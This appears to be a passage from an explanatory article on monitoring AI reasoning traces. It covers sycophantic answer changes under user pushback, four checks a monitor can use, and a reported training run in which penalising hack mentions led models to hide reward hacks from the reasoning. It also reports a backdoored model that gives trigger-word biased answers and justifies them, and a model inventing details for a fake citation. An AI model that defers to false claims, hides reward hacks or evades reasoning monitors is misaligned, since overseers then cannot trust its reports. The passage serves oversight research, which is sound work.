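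GPT-5.2 labelled every sentence in 235,765 traces from two reasoning models. One label, self-reflection, marked sentences where the model revisits its own answer instead of the medical facts. When the user challenged an earlier answer, the models gave in less than 2% of the time if the trace contained little self-reflection, but about 77% of the time if self-reflection made up more than 40% of the trace. The prompt contained the verified answer in all these trials, so the models weren't giving in for lack of information.

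Self-reflection and giving in are strongly linked, but the self-reflection may result from giving in rather than cause it. A model that has already accepted the user's claim needs to explain why its earlier answer was wrong, and that explanation would count as self-reflection. Ping and colleagues state that their data don't establish a cause or a direction. Differences between the two models may also contribute to the link, since one gave in on about 12% of these trials and the other on about 2%.

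When the false claim came with the original question, however, the rate of giving in stayed roughly flat no matter how much the model reflected on itself. This result matters more for hints, because most hint experiments also put the hint in the original question. Heavy self-reflection may therefore be a useful warning sign in conversations where a user pushes back, but there the monitor can already see the pushback. There is no comparable evidence that a single "Wait" in answer to a fresh question should raise suspicion.

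What a model reconsiders may matter more than how much it reconsiders. Ping and colleagues print two traces in which Qwen3-235B is given the same false claim with the same kind of made-up citation. In one, the user provides the citation after the model has answered. The model uses 62% of its reasoning to examine the claim, identifies the citation as implausible and keeps its answer. In the other, the citation comes with the question, and only 20% of the reasoning is about the claim. The model doesn't recognize that the study is fake and invents an author and a method for it.

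### Four ways to check

A monitor that can do more than read has several options, each suited to a different question.

| Check | What it can show | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again without the hint | How often the hint changes the outcome | Knowing what to remove, and many runs |
| Resample around the revision | Whether the written argument moves the answer | The full trace and the ability to restart it |
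| Probe the activations | Which answer the model favours as it writes, and perhaps whether a hint is at work | Access to the model's internals, and labelled examples |
| Record a judgement before the model sees the user's view | What the model thought without that view | A view that arrives separately, or that someone can set aside |

The simplest check is to rerun the prompt without the hint, and even a few runs can be informative. Suppose the model answers B in 60% of runs with the hint and in none of ten runs without it. The rate without the hint could still be as high as 26% (a one-sided 95% limit), so the hint would account for at least $(60-26)/60\approx 57\%$ of the hinted B answers.

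It is difficult to know which details to remove from the prompt. To test all 22 details for 500 thyroid patients, with 2,000 traces per prompt, Bürger and colleagues would have needed 23 million traces from one small model, so they first screened out details with little effect. Some influences aren't in the prompt. Bogdan and colleagues describe a model trained to answer "B" whenever a question contains the word "government". In their preliminary experiments, such a model wrote traces that justified its biased answers. Removing the professor from the prompt would not remove that bias.

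Resampling is the right check for whether the argument about noon influenced the model. By itself, it can't show whether the professor prompted the model to think of that argument, so a monitor interested in hints has to combine it with plain runs. Anyone who sees only a summary of the trace can't use resampling.

Probes are the only one of these checks that might give evidence about an individual trace without further runs. They did about as well as a text monitor or better in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments, and once trained they should take much less compute than hundreds of repeat runs. But whoever runs the monitor may not know which kind of hint to train a probe for. And since the training labels come from single pairs of runs, a probe could be accurate on average without establishing whether the hint caused a particular revision.

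The last option is meant to prevent the problem as well as detect it. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had five Gemini models write down their main claims, evidence and confidence before reading a user's reply. Bui then gave them a rule to keep well-supported claims if the user's complaint was vague, and to investigate if it was specific.

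In one experiment, models wrote reports or calculations and a simulated user complained about them. In 75 trials where the work was acceptable and the complaint mistaken, models that made no record spoiled the work in 41 (54.7%), compared with nine (12.0%) when they made a record before the complaint and 34 (45.3%) when they made the same kind of record after reading it. The early record made them only slightly less likely to act on valid corrections. They fixed 23 of 25 flawed pieces of work with it and 24 without a record. On a separate set of hard exam questions, prompts that told the models to stand firm reduced mistaken reversals only by making them reject more valid hints.

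Bui suggests that timing makes a difference because a model that has read the objection writes a weaker record, one that agrees with the complaint. If the early record gives C with 80% confidence and the model moves to B after hearing from the professor, a monitor also has evidence of the first answer that doesn't come from the revision itself. The monitor still can't be sure that the professor caused the change, because models also change answers on a second attempt. Asking some copies of the model to reconsider without giving them the professor's opinion would help separate the professor's influence from the effect of a second attempt.

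The method has limits. The simulated complaints were mostly brief and unsupported. In a financial task, smaller models sometimes kept wrong calculations when the user's hint was right. In the usual hint experiment, the professor's opinion comes with the question, so no record can be made beforehand. Bui mentions a related method, Self-Blinding, in which a fresh copy of the model judges the case before seeing context that might bias it, but someone still has to decide which parts of the prompt might do so.

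Frontier models agreed with flawed traces on questions they could answer on their own, so a monitor that answered the question before reading the trace might be harder to mislead. It would still miss cases like the Mercury trace if it accepted both readings of "day".

### Penalising what a trace admits

Developers could also try to train the problem away by penalising traces in which the model admits to taking a shortcut, but this can go wrong. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in a Google training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. They say the result illustrates why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in the LessWrong discussion thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details.

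The run was small and not part of any production model. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in hacking-related words, although it comes from only two runs.

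If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would therefore have detected slightly fewer hacks even though the total had risen considerably.

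A similar penalty could affect revisions towards a hint. Some of R1's traces credit the professor for a change of answer. If training penalized such statements, the model might stop deferring to the professor, or it might defer just as often and give only the argument about noon. Google's run suggests that the second outcome is a real risk, though that run did not involve training on hints.

If a monitor starts with a 50% estimate that the model hacked, and traces never report hacks that didn't happen, then a trace that reports no hack should lower the estimate to 10% at the start of Google's run, but only to 27% at the end.
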